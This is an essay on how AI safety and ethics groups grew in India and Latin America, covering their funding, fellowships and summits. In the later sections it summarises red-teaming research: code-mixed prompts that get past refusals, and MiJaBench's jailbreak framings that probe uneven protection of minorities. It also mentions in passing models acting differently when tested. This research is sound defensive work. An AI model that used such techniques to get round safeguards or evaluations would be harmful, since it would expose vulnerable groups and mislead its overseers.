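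Impact Academy had far more money. Its *Brief Theory of Change and Plans* reports more than $3 million for the organisation and its projects in 2023. Vilhelm Skoglund, Sebastian Schmidt and Lowe Lundin founded it in February that year, after running a training programme that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Impact Academy aimed to help "global talent" reduce global catastrophic risks, and it planned an Indian edition of its programme.

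It then incubated Axiom Futures, an initiative based in India. In June 2024 Axiom began a two-month alignment fellowship in Bangalore, with a stipend, housing, mentors from safety labs and a week in London. Axiom also offered an eight-to-ten-week online course, mainly for Indians at home and abroad (Axiom Futures, *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India*, 2024).

Impact Academy's own Global AI Safety Fellowship was open to scientists and engineers from any country. It paid for three to six months at a partner organisation, and the four named partners were all in Britain or California. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024) offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Neither organisation seems to have published how many people finished these fellowships or where they went next, so it is hard to tell whether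 the money built a field in India or mostly helped talented people leave.

AI Safety India wanted to do more of the work in India. Its founder, Aditya Raj, had started the EA group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala. Raj's team adapted the *AI Safety Atlas* into a free ten-week course with more coding, and planned an Indian research fellowship modelled on MATS. One of AI Safety India's advisers worked for ML4Good and AI Safety Collab. The team sought at least $6,710 through a Manifund appeal, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, hoping to train more than 100 people, but the appeal raised nothing.

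Students at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi also offered an eight-week course that used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship*. In *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant in ML4Good's 2024 German camp mentions hopes of reaching India, but none of the camps ML4Good announced for spring and summer 2026 was there.

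### Rights researchers take up safety

India's digital-rights groups had other origins. The Centre for Internet and Society has studied internet policy since 2008, and the Internet Freedom Foundation grew out of a campaign for net neutrality in the mid-2010s. The Centre for Communication Governance is part of the National Law University in Delhi. Urvashi Aneja founded Digital Futures Lab, which researches technology and society. Its *Vision* says that new technologies do good only when their design and governance centre on social justice.

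Two of these groups now work on "safety" by name. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compared existing and planned AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions to see what Southern countries could learn from them. It counted bias and low digital literacy among the local risks a Southern institute should consider. The researchers also worried that governments were moving away from safety towards innovation, a worry many people in the safety community would share. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, funded them, so this interest in safety did not depend on effective altruists.

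Digital Futures Lab uses the language of both AI safety and AI ethics. In spring 2026, Aneja attended a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore and gave a keynote in Berlin on AI and "the Fight for Social Justice". A colleague went to Lusaka for "EarthKeepers vs AI Empires", a gathering about how the AI industry's supply chains affect indigenous communities and their land. The group's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) reports all three events.

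University researchers are even harder to place in one camp. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, in Chennai, has "responsible AI" in its name, but one of its fellows, the lawyer Vibhav Mittal, gave the main talk at AI Safety Community Events' *AI Safety Meet-Up India*, straight after a briefing on BlueDot. *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, by Basotia and Kashyap, describes a student project that tests language models for bias by caste, religion and linguistic identity. An American ethics researcher would recognise the method, but the students call their work "AI safety".

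Little is documented about what these people think of the other camp. Public attacks, refusals to share a platform or statements of allegiance would be good evidence, but they are hard to find in India. The EA India organisers wrote at length about careers, funding and belonging without mentioning AI ethics, and did not ask about it in their survey. They may have been indifferent to it, or the subject may never have come up.

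### A Kenyan argument about India

The 2023 paper that argued for India's importance in governing catastrophic AI risk came from the ILINA Program, not from an Indian institution. Abungu and colleagues observed that most research on the subject dealt with the United States, China and Europe, and that Open Philanthropy, in a hiring round that year, preferred specialists in American, European, British or Chinese policy. They thought this was a mistake, because an AI system that escapes human control is dangerous wherever someone builds it.

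They made four claims about countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil:

1. Developers might train very capable models there, either on a national supercomputer or in data centres that they rent through the cloud. The host government's rules would then apply.
2. Companies need people to rate models' answers during training. If much of that work takes place in a country, its government has some influence over how companies do it.
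3. If companies keep releasing powerful models openly, local developers could modify one and make it more dangerous.
4. Southern countries have helped to write and use international rules before, and could do so for AI.

Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that the first three matter only if companies keep training models in roughly the same way and in places they can choose freely. The fourth relies on analogies. In climate negotiations, some Southern governments argued that cutting emissions would slow their growth. In patent disputes, they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. Both arguments affected the rules that followed. Abungu and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if these governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development.

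### "0.0001 percent"

Balaraman Ravindran, who founded CeRAI and chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, came close to that position after the summit in a podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He thought existential risk was a reasonable subject for countries that do not rely on AI for basic services. In poorer countries, he said, AI could improve health care and schooling for huge numbers of people, so it would be wrong to open the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk".

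He gave no basis for that figure, which is 10,000 times lower than the 1 per cent that AlgorithmWatch used as its example of longtermist arithmetic. Someone who accepted the higher figure is unlikely to agree that the subject can wait. His argument about priorities is stronger. An estimate of extinction risk does not help a government decide whether to put an AI system in rural clinics, because the government needs to know whether the system gives safe advice.

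Ravindran is not hostile to the safety community. He recommends the International AI Safety Report, though he prefers an earlier edition, and he sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Asked for the most overused term in AI safety, he named both "existential risk" and "explainability", a term common in responsible-AI guidelines. He thinks emotional dependence on AI is the risk people most neglect, and he says there are enough researchers to study it alongside extinction and biological weapons.

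His account of India's position partly supports the 2023 paper. He thinks openly available models will make the side effects of frontier AI hard to contain, which is close to the paper's third claim. But he sees the most capable models as concentrated in two countries, and thinks governments will probably control access to them. He suggests that India use its large market as leverage, which is not among the paper's four claims. He would also like India to catch up with those two countries, which few people who fear an AI race would welcome.

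### What the summit did with the word

The 2023 Bletchley Park summit was about AI "safety". India called its own an AI "impact" summit, as the Atlantic Council (2025) noted before the event. Ravindran's working group still had "safety" in its name. Its members were countries and international organisations, and it had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan.

The group held a public meeting at IIT Madras in December 2025. The draft programme in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) put Aneja and Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance on a panel with speakers from Anthropic and Microsoft. Another panel was to include Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The speakers were provisional, but the organisers were evidently comfortable mixing them.

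That second panel was about an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests, data and advice for countries with few resources. By the time the group presented its results, the project was called the Trusted AI Commons. Ravindran defends the broader word "trusted", arguing that people must also be able to see that a system is safe. The word may also have been easier politically. Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission said at the summit that some people see talk of safe or trusted AI as an attempt to stifle innovation.

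Sharing a label can require little commitment. The Commons did not receive enough money to develop anything of its own, so it will begin by collecting what others have made. The group's second product, a guidance note on AI governance, won the support of 22 countries, but Ravindran says almost none would have endorsed it if it had been prescriptive. AI companies also committed to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Abhishek Singh said that every model developer had agreed, but Ravindran later said that two companies had declined to sign.

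Ravindran also rejects the complaint, common in the Western press, that India had sidelined safety. He estimates that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This does not refute the complaint, because the estimate includes events on access to AI, the subject that critics said had replaced safety.

The two communities also held their own gatherings around the summit. On 4 February, Indian organisers held an online meeting to coordinate safety work before the summit, advertised in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026). The EA India organisers report that about 70 people attended what was probably the same event. On 18 February, about 250 officials, company staff and researchers attended a day-long event on international coordination in New Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety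 Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

The same day, more than 40 civil-society and research organisations, mostly from the global South, held a round table called "Redlines to Baselines". CIPESA (2026), an African digital-rights group, names IT for Change, the Centre for Communication Governance, Research ICT Africa and Chile's Derechos Digitales among the organisers. The Future Society, a safety think tank, was also an organiser.

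The discussion built on a "New Deal for the AI Economy", an initiative led by the Indian organisation IT for Change that calls for a different model of AI development. Its criticism of mainstream AI policy is broader than anything in the dispute between safety and ethics, and concerns who runs the AI economy and who benefits from it. The title mentions neither safety nor ethics. The Centre for Communication Governance had a place in the government's programme and also helped to organise this more critical meeting.

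### A network with two names

On 20 February, Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI and three partners launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The partners were South Africa's Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The session's own title called it an "AI Safety Research Network", as Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) shows. Aneja told the audience that the network would do "field building", which is also the safety community's term for recruiting and connecting people. She announced five projects for the first year:

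- tests of how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

None of them is about losing control of advanced AI. The speakers at the launch wanted "safety" to cover other harms. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken. The local phrase translates literally into English as having thrown away water, so the chatbot may not send her to a clinic. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, worried that a farming assistant with a male voice could provoke violence against women in some homes. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, added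 environmental damage and disinformation, and argued that whoever writes the tests decides which harms count.

Sibande's example is a safety failure by anyone's definition, because a patient could die. Chair's example is more speculative, and laboratory testing alone could not settle it. Researchers would have to study households that use the tool. The network wants to do this kind of work, and its founders are probably better placed to do it than a laboratory in San Francisco.

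Thigo also suggested a Global South AI Safety Report with an "expansive definition" of safety. In May the network announced a report with that name, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. The editors hope to publish it before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Also in May, the network asked the United Nations in a submission for independent evaluation and for attention to two of the critics' concerns, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

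The network may find it hard to stay independent of the government. Ravindran says that no government backs it but it has the "blessing" of the IndiaAI Mission, and Abhishek Singh promised it support. Singh also said that the government's main aim was to spread the use of AI. Aneja pointed out that Southern governments and courts already use AI systems, so the network may have to criticise projects that its patrons want to succeed. Ravindran also saw a difficulty in several similar networks starting at once, and asked them to work together rather than compete.

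### Filters that fail in mixed languages

Some Indian computer scientists argue that AI safety is a question of fairness because safeguards protect people better in some languages than in others. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) bases this argument on several of the team's earlier experiments. Somnath Banerjee and Animesh Mukherjee work at IIT Kharagpur. Rima Hazra has posts at TCG CREST, an Indian research institute, and at Eindhoven in the Netherlands.

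In one experiment, the team translated 3,150 harmful or borderline requests into ten languages and gave them to openly available models such as Llama and Qwen. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in languages with little training data, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The team reduced the problem by finding the parts of each model most responsible for harmful answers in a given language and adjusting only those parts, which make up about 3 per cent of the model's parameters.

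Many Indians routinely code-mix, combining two languages such as Hindi and English in one sentence. Harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in plain English and about 69 per cent when code-mixed. In some Hindi and Arabic cases the rate passed 90 per cent. The team found that mixing languages draws a model's attention away from words such as "violence" that would normally trigger a refusal. A correction that restored this attention recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety. On those averages, roughly one harmful request in five would still succeed, about twice the rate in plain English.

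In a third experiment, when a fact in a model was edited using English, the change often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company could therefore correct dangerous medical misinformation for English speakers but leave it in place for speakers of other languages.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that multilingual safety is an issue of "fairness and participation", since the failures fall mostly on people who are already marginalised. Their results support the fairness claim well, at least for the open models they tested, though newer or larger systems may do better. The results don't show that participation is needed, because most of the failures are what Orembo calls model risks, which an engineer in California could fix without consulting any Hindi speakers.

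The case for participation is stronger in the team's work on cultural harm, which covered 11 cultures and subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Models that looked safe on standard toxicity tests still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. The team then trained the models on preferences collected from people in those cultures, which substantially reduced harmful answers and often improved useful ones.

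## What did Latin American groups do with the labels?

Two programmes with large American grants introduced students in Latin America to AI safety, and both have closed. Most of the remaining groups depend on volunteers. Some of the most original work now called AI safety comes from a Brazilian university team with no visible ties to effective altruism.

### Condor Camp

Condor Camp started as a research project by Renan Araújo at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. After a pilot and a year of experiments, Carmen Medina replaced Araújo as director, according to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*. Rethink Priorities remained the camp's fiscal sponsor, which usually means holding a project's money and handling its legal paperwork. Araújo, a Brazilian lawyer, had previously worked on criminal justice reform and led a nonprofit that advised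 people in prison. That work could easily have brought him to AI through the ethics community, which was already criticising risk scores in American courts.

Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023 for Brazilian students to discuss "topics related to existential risk". Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a second grant of $652,465 in 2024 and describes the camp in the same words. By then the programme had narrowed its focus from catastrophes in general to AI, the subject of its third camp, held in Mexico City in February 2024.

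Applied mathematics students from the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university, filled seven of the 17 Brazilian places at that camp. They also attended a Latin American effective-altruism conference. FGV's *Condor Camp* describes the camp as an international event on "humanitarian problems", although for the donor it was about existential risk. This is the sort of translation Merry described.

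Condor Camp reported that a quarter of its alumni were building the AI safety community and nearly as many had done some research, but only 4 per cent, or about one person per camp of 20, held positions in the field. Two alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and started a class on it at FGV. In the latest cohort, 82 per cent thought they would probably not have achieved as much without the camp. BlueDot, by contrast, thought most of its own graduates would have reached the field anyway.

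In November 2024 Condor took the camp to South Africa, where 24 people attended. It spent $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant. Staff asked participants before and after the week what obstacles they faced to a career in AI safety.

| Barrier | People naming it before | People naming it after |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing enough | 15 | 8 |
| Too few contacts | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
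| Lack of funding | 5 | 10 |

With so few participants, only the first and last rows show much of a change. Participants left feeling they knew more about the field, and had apparently learned that it had little money for them. A third applied for entry-level positions, and two got past the early rounds. Others founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

A Brazilian team used mostly American money to take a programme from one country in the Global South to another. In its funding proposal, the team listed among the main risks that the camp might not "translate to the South African context", and planned to address this by involving local advisers and organisers. It relied on them more than planned because one of its own staff left.

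### Why did the programmes close?

The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City was even more international. Open Philanthropy gave $390,155 to Angela Aristizábal for a "global research program" on catastrophic AI risk, hosted by the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM). *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (Aristizábal and Fernandez, 2023) invited students and early-career researchers from any country to spend January and February 2024 on a project with a mentor. Mentors received $1,000 for about an hour a week and could work from abroad. The announcement also promised contact with AI researchers visiting the city that winter, so the fellowship may have done more to gather people from the field in Mexico for two months than to recruit Mexicans.

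Both programmes had closed by 2026, when a Brazilian researcher mapped AI safety in the region. Neither seems to have publicly explained why. The collapse of FTX does not fit as the cause, because both programmes received these grants after it.

The Brazilian researcher blames a lack of senior people and permanent institutions. That fits what is known about both programmes. Rethink Priorities sponsored Condor, but no Brazilian university had taken the programme over. The Mexican fellowship had a university host, but its grant went to one named person. Without a department to replace people who leave, a project like this can easily end when its organisers move on or its donor loses interest.

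### The groups that remain

The largest AI safety group in the region is now the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded in 2024. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* (2026), the group has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp community and has run eight BlueDot courses. It has helped five members into full-time jobs in the field and 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes, including eight at ML4Good. For its own 13-week course, BAISH looks for people with good English and an interest in subjects such as existential risk.

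BAISH also started AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), a research scholarship that Coefficient Giving supports. It had six scholars in its first round, in late 2025, and will have 15 in its second. According to BAISH, scholars receive $600 a month for six months of work at 20 hours a week, plus a computing budget. This may be the closest thing in the region to a paid first step in research, and students can take it without leaving Argentina.

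BAISH's website lists seven pieces of work its members produced in 2025. Joaquín Machulsky's master's thesis, in Spanish, uses a simple task with handwritten digits to study debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Sprejer and colleagues studied whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. De Leo and colleagues won first place in a hackathon for finding four ways to get round a proposed moratorium on superintelligence and suggesting ten amendments. None of the seven is about Argentina, labour or discrimination. BAISH has adopted the foreign list of concerns almost unchanged, and its members have contributed to it.

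The hub has 16 volunteers, and its existing grants do not allow it to pay salaries. Its directors donated the money for a part-time operations manager and some community managers.

In 2025, newcomers in Buenos Aires could also take Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course*, which used BlueDot's syllabus for governance and the French-made *AI Safety Atlas* for alignment.

Groups in other countries changed the content more. AI Safety Colombia, which had worked with ML4Good on a camp in April 2025, ran the Bogotá hub of a hackathon in June 2026. Apart Research, which organises AI safety research sprints, had set up 17 such hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The main organiser in Bogotá, a political scientist, describes the event in *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The speakers in Bogotá included two people behind SESGO, a Spanish-language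 test for bias in language models, and a co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI.

Two teams from the hub won prizes. One compiled a dataset of attacks that Colombian armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones, and the other studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead to social bias. Judges also commended a test for bias in transitional justice, the system Colombia uses to deal with crimes from its long internal conflict. People here kept the word "safety" and applied it to local problems, some of which the ethics community would consider its own. The prizes were regional, so they don't show how the work compares with research elsewhere.

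The weekend cost about $104 per person, and 179 people applied for roughly 40 places. The organiser concluded that neither talent nor money was the main constraint. Organising had to be done at night and at weekends, around a full-time job, and nobody had time to continue the projects afterwards.

Members of AI Safety México read the International AI Safety Report together before a regional AI conference in 2026, looking for concerns "from a Latin American perspective". In *About SALA AI*, a member describes asking a Google DeepMind researcher about deepfakes, which the report says especially harm women and girls. The member also asked a scientist at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. AI Safety Brazil takes a similarly broad approach, which the researcher who mapped the region calls "full-spectrum", from bias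 to catastrophe.

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), based in Spain but working on the whole Spanish-speaking world, kept the wider set of catastrophes that Condor had dropped. Most of its first staff were Colombian or Mexican. It started with three months' funding, which it decided to spend on a report about food after a nuclear war. Smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, but countries such as Argentina and Uruguay might still feed themselves, so planning there could reduce shortages elsewhere. Its AI plans were mainly about Spain, which the European Union had chosen as a testing ground for its new rules. ORCG accepted the movement's idea of catastrophic risk but asked which catastrophes its own region could do most about.

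The groups have also tried to organise regionally. The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) launched online in June 2025 with 64 attendees, and BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* says the European Network for AI Safety inspired LANAIS. LANAIS hoped to build a Latin American presence that "speaks with its own voice". Its website uses both camps' vocabulary, calling for people to develop AI "safely and ethically". The effort depended heavily on a few people. Fernando Avalos, an engineer at ORCG, for example, announced the network and also wrote a paper with Sprejer of BAISH.

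### Digesting the foreign model

The Brazilian researcher also used the 2026 map to argue how Latin Americans should approach AI safety. The researcher had managed a programme on democracy and technology at the Oxford Internet Institute, and wanted to know how a Brazilian could contribute to work on existential risk while also meeting the region's needs. The map describes three possible postures.

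The first is to fit in by training local people for laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in richer countries. The second is to build the region's own models and computing power in parallel. The researcher's main example is Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates and trains on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The researcher found no systematic safety tests of the model.

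The third posture, which the researcher prefers, is to reshape foreign methods and institutions into something of the region's own and use the result to influence the global agenda. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s called this kind of reshaping *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. They thought artists should eat European culture and grow stronger from it, rather than imitate or reject it. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed up the idea as "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun that combines Hamlet's line with the name of an indigenous people whom European travellers described as cannibals.

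Antropofagia resembles Acharya's localisation but has a further requirement. A local group has localised an idea once it fits at home. To reshape AI safety through antropofagia, the group must also produce something that foreigners need. The researcher thinks the region's AI laws only partly meet that standard. Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia all took the EU's AI Act as a model for limiting harm from AI in use, but none of their laws or bills contains a provision on loss of control, and only Brazil's bill uses some of the vocabulary of frontier risk.

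The researcher also looks for ideas that both camps could share, and chooses "gradual disempowerment", a 2025 argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In this scenario, companies, governments and cultural institutions replace people with AI one task at a time, without any machine seizing power. Eventually these institutions no longer need human workers, citizens or audiences, and have little reason to listen to them. Latin American writers have long described something similar as dependency, in which a country relies so heavily on foreign capital and technology that it can no longer make its own decisions. The researcher calls the two concerns "the same worry at different time horizons".

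The comparison is useful, but the two worries lead to different remedies. Dependency benefits the foreign companies and governments that gain the power others lose, but in the disempowerment scenario even they may eventually lose control. Someone worried about dependency might therefore want Brazil to build powerful AI of its own, while someone worried about disempowerment could see that as one more country handing decisions to machines. They could still do a good deal of work together on keeping people in charge of courts, welfare offices and elections.

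The Brazilian researcher takes the distraction argument seriously but attributes it to Timnit Gebru and Emile Torres, who both work in the United States, rather than to any Latin American critic. The researcher describes the rivalry to find a way around it, unlike AlgorithmWatch, which had imported it to take part.

### Safe for whom?

The researcher's best example of antropofagia is MiJaBench, the Minority Jailbreaking Benchmark, from the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil. Safety researchers who test models with jailbreaks often report one overall score. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of attack to test whether models protect some minorities from hate speech better than others.

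They took 2,000 hateful texts about each of 13 groups in English and 9 in Portuguese from existing collections. They avoided translating them because an insult can lose its meaning in another language. A watermelon, for example, can be part of a racist slur in the United States but has no such meaning in Portuguese. A language model combined each text with a setting, such as history or science fiction, and one of four general ways of getting round a model's refusals. This produced 43,961 prompts covering 16 groups.

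Brito and colleagues gave all the prompts to 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Three large models then voted on whether each answer was harmful, and they matched human judgements about 90 per cent of the time on a sample of 2,112. The main measure was the defence rate, the share of attacks that a model resists. For the seven groups that appear in both languages, these were the average differences from the overall rate, in percentage points:

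| Target of the attack | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Indigenous peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Within a single model, the gap between two groups reached 42 points. Larger models were safer on average but often protected groups less evenly. In the Qwen family, a small model resisted only 2 per cent of attacks, so its rates for different groups were almost equal. A much larger model resisted 16 per cent overall, but the rate was 31 per cent for attacks on Black people and only 7 or 8 per cent for attacks on people with mental or physical disabilities.

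Brito and colleagues think developers have taught models to recognise the groups most prominent in American debates, instead of a general idea of harm. That is plausible, but each group had its own set of hateful texts, so some of the gap may come from differences in how openly hateful those texts were.

Brito and colleagues also tried a remedy, training a small Llama model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. They left every example about Native Americans out of the training, but the model's defence rate for attacks on that group still rose from 32 to 73 per cent, so the effect extended beyond the groups in the training examples. The model may also have learned to refuse too much, but they had no harmless requests to test this with.

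The Brazilian researcher values MiJaBench partly because other studies, including one by Banerjee and colleagues in India, have found that safeguards weaken in languages with less training data. But the gaps between groups in MiJaBench are smaller in Portuguese than in English, so it is stronger evidence that protection depends on which group is targeted than that Portuguese speakers are at particular risk. The models tested included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the exact figures will have changed.

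Even so, MiJaBench fits the third posture well. It applies a method from AI safety to the question of whom a model is safe for, which could have come from *Gender Shades*. Brito and colleagues published their data and code for anyone to use, but their work will reshape the global agenda only if developers elsewhere adopt it. They also did the work with Brazilian public money, as part of a project on digital humans.

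### Whose money, whose agenda?

Most other safety work in the region has relied on foreign donors. The Brazilian researcher believes Open Philanthropy has given roughly $800,000 to build AI safety capacity there. The true figure must be higher, because Condor Camp's two grants alone come to $953,662, and the Mexican fellowship brings the total to $1,343,817. Some of the difference may depend on what counts as regional funding, since Condor also worked in South Africa and the fellowship accepted people from anywhere. But the higher total makes the researcher's worry about fragile funding look more serious, because all of that money went to the two programmes that closed. BAISH lists four grants totalling $60,500, not counting the money for AISAR.

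The researcher also sees a legitimacy problem. When American donors close to effective altruism fund nearly every safety programme, local institutions hesitate to join for fear of looking like branches of someone else's movement. Without those institutions, the programmes cannot find the permanent homes that would make them less dependent on the donors. Araújo had heard about professors who warn students off the field, and such professors are unlikely to host its programmes.

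The safety groups have unusually few donors, and those donors often have a clear view of which risks matter. A group that wants to study bias in Colombian courts may reasonably wonder whether such a donor would pay for it. Foreign money alone can't explain this wariness, since rights groups in many countries have relied on foreign grants for decades, and Latam-GPT, a project about technological independence, has major support from Amazon's cloud-computing business.

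Two readers who commented on the map had other doubts. One, a Brazilian who had worked on AI's effects for about three years, found the national debate both too ambitious and not ambitious enough, and thought it mixed together regulation, misinformation, social media and AI strategy. This reader suspected that the government did not know what it wanted from AI, and saw the same lack of focus among Brazilians close to effective altruism.

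The other commenter, who knew the situation of young people in Chile, thought they strongly preferred local projects without a good case that such projects would have much effect. The commenter argued that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. This argument for fitting in is strong if the aim is to influence the companies that build frontier models, since none of them is in Latin America, but weaker for problems that outsiders may not notice, such as a bias in Spanish or an armed group's drones.

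### "Safety" in official hands

Governments brought the word "safety" to the region too. After the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Brazil's science ministry invited Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo, to join the expert panel for an international report on AI safety, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence*. Brookings (2025), an American think tank, presented a project on AI safety and the "global majority". The project's contributor for Africa came from the ILINA Program, and the one for Latin America came from the Trust and Safety Foundation, whose field grew out of moderating online platforms.

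Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, want Brazil to have its own version of the British and American AI safety institutes. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes a technical and advisory body that would balance risks against opportunities. CEBRI's Portuguese text attributes the longer name partly to a growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the risks of AI and undervalues its development. It also notes that Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

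The Brazilian researcher considers this proposal another example of antropofagia, because it redesigns the institute for a country that mostly uses other people's models. But the name suggests that the proposal is less independent, and follows wealthier governments that had already moved from safety towards economic opportunity. It keeps the safety label but softens it for people who want faster development, rather than for critics who want more justice.

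An event at FGV in Rio, *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, came closer to those critics' views. It invited people to challenge "Western-centric assumptions" about safety and to work out the risks of particular technologies in their own settings. FGV had also sent students to Condor Camp. Like the University of Cape Town, it could therefore host both an imported version of AI safety and a challenge to it.

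### Older neighbours

Safety groups entered a debate that was already mostly about bias, jobs, surveillance, data extraction and national independence. Its participants included Derechos Digitales, Tierra Común and Coding Rights, a Brazilian group that examines technology from a feminist point of view. According to the Brazilian researcher, existential risk is a new topic in the region, and people are still arguing about whether it belongs in the debate.

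It is unclear how these older organisations regard the safety groups. Derechos Digitales has worked with at least one foreign safety organisation, The Future Society, when both helped organise the "Redlines to Baselines" round table in Delhi. But working with an international think tank is different from working with a student group in Buenos Aires, and one joint event is little evidence of what Derechos Digitales thinks of existential risk. It is also unclear whether Coding Rights is hostile to the safety groups, friendly to them or just occupied with other work.

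People in AI safety have been more distant from AI ethics than hostile to it. The Brazilian researcher left AI ethics off the map, saying that it mattered but others could map it better. This is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence.

Some of the two sides' work is becoming hard to tell apart. The Pulitzer Center (2026) supports a project in Mexico that teaches local institutions and communities to test AI systems themselves before the country's 2027 elections. The project's organisers call this accountability and want to take evaluation away from the companies. The Brazilian researcher wants a publicly funded institute to evaluate models for the region's own weak points, including language barriers and disinformation, and calls this work safety.

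## Do people and ideas also travel the other way?

The word "export" describes the syllabuses, grants and camps that spread from the United States and Britain better than it describes the people. Several founders of the two communities were immigrants to those countries, and some of the trainees have since moved there too.

### Founders from elsewhere

Nick Bostrom, who comes from Sweden, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Jaan Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, made his fortune at Skype and co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Two years later he helped start the Future of Life Institute with the Swedish-born Max Tegmark. On the ethics side, Timnit Gebru left Ethiopia as a teenager during its war with Eritrea and received asylum in the United States. Joy Buolamwini grew up mostly in Mississippi, in a Ghanaian family. Abeba Birhane,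 also from Ethiopia, became a cognitive scientist in Dublin and still works there.

These biographies show that both communities attracted people from many countries, but they are weaker evidence of where the ideas came from. Tallinn began to worry about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. Bostrom tried out early ideas on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Many of these transhumanists were American. Gebru co-founded the network Black in AI in 2017 after seeing only a handful of Black researchers among thousands of people at a leading conference.

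For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs on photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, as well as three Nordic countries. But two of the three companies they examined were American, and their argument grew out of American research on race and gender.

Birhane is a better example of someone bringing ideas from Africa into the debate. Her essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* appeared in 2020, and her work on fairness draws partly on ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become persons through other people. Birhane was born in Ethiopia, where ubuntu is not a local tradition, so she may have learned about it through reading rather than upbringing.

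The money has mixed origins too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the fellowship in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The fund is backed by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who took up the largely American idea that the fellows study.

### Leaving home

A programme that brings Brazilians or Kenyans into AI safety may build a field in their own countries, or it may supply staff to organisations in London and Washington. The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's safety groups named several people from the region who work in northern institutions, including Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Jonathan Dannevig, an Argentine at ERA, a fellowship programme also in Cambridge; and Caio Vieira Machado, a Brazilian at The Future Society.

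Renan Araújo, who started Condor Camp, is on the same list. He is now director of programmes at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, where he leads research on international governance and runs a policy fellowship. IAPS's *Renan Araujo* says he still advises Condor, which it says aims to connect talented Brazilians with "world-class opportunities".

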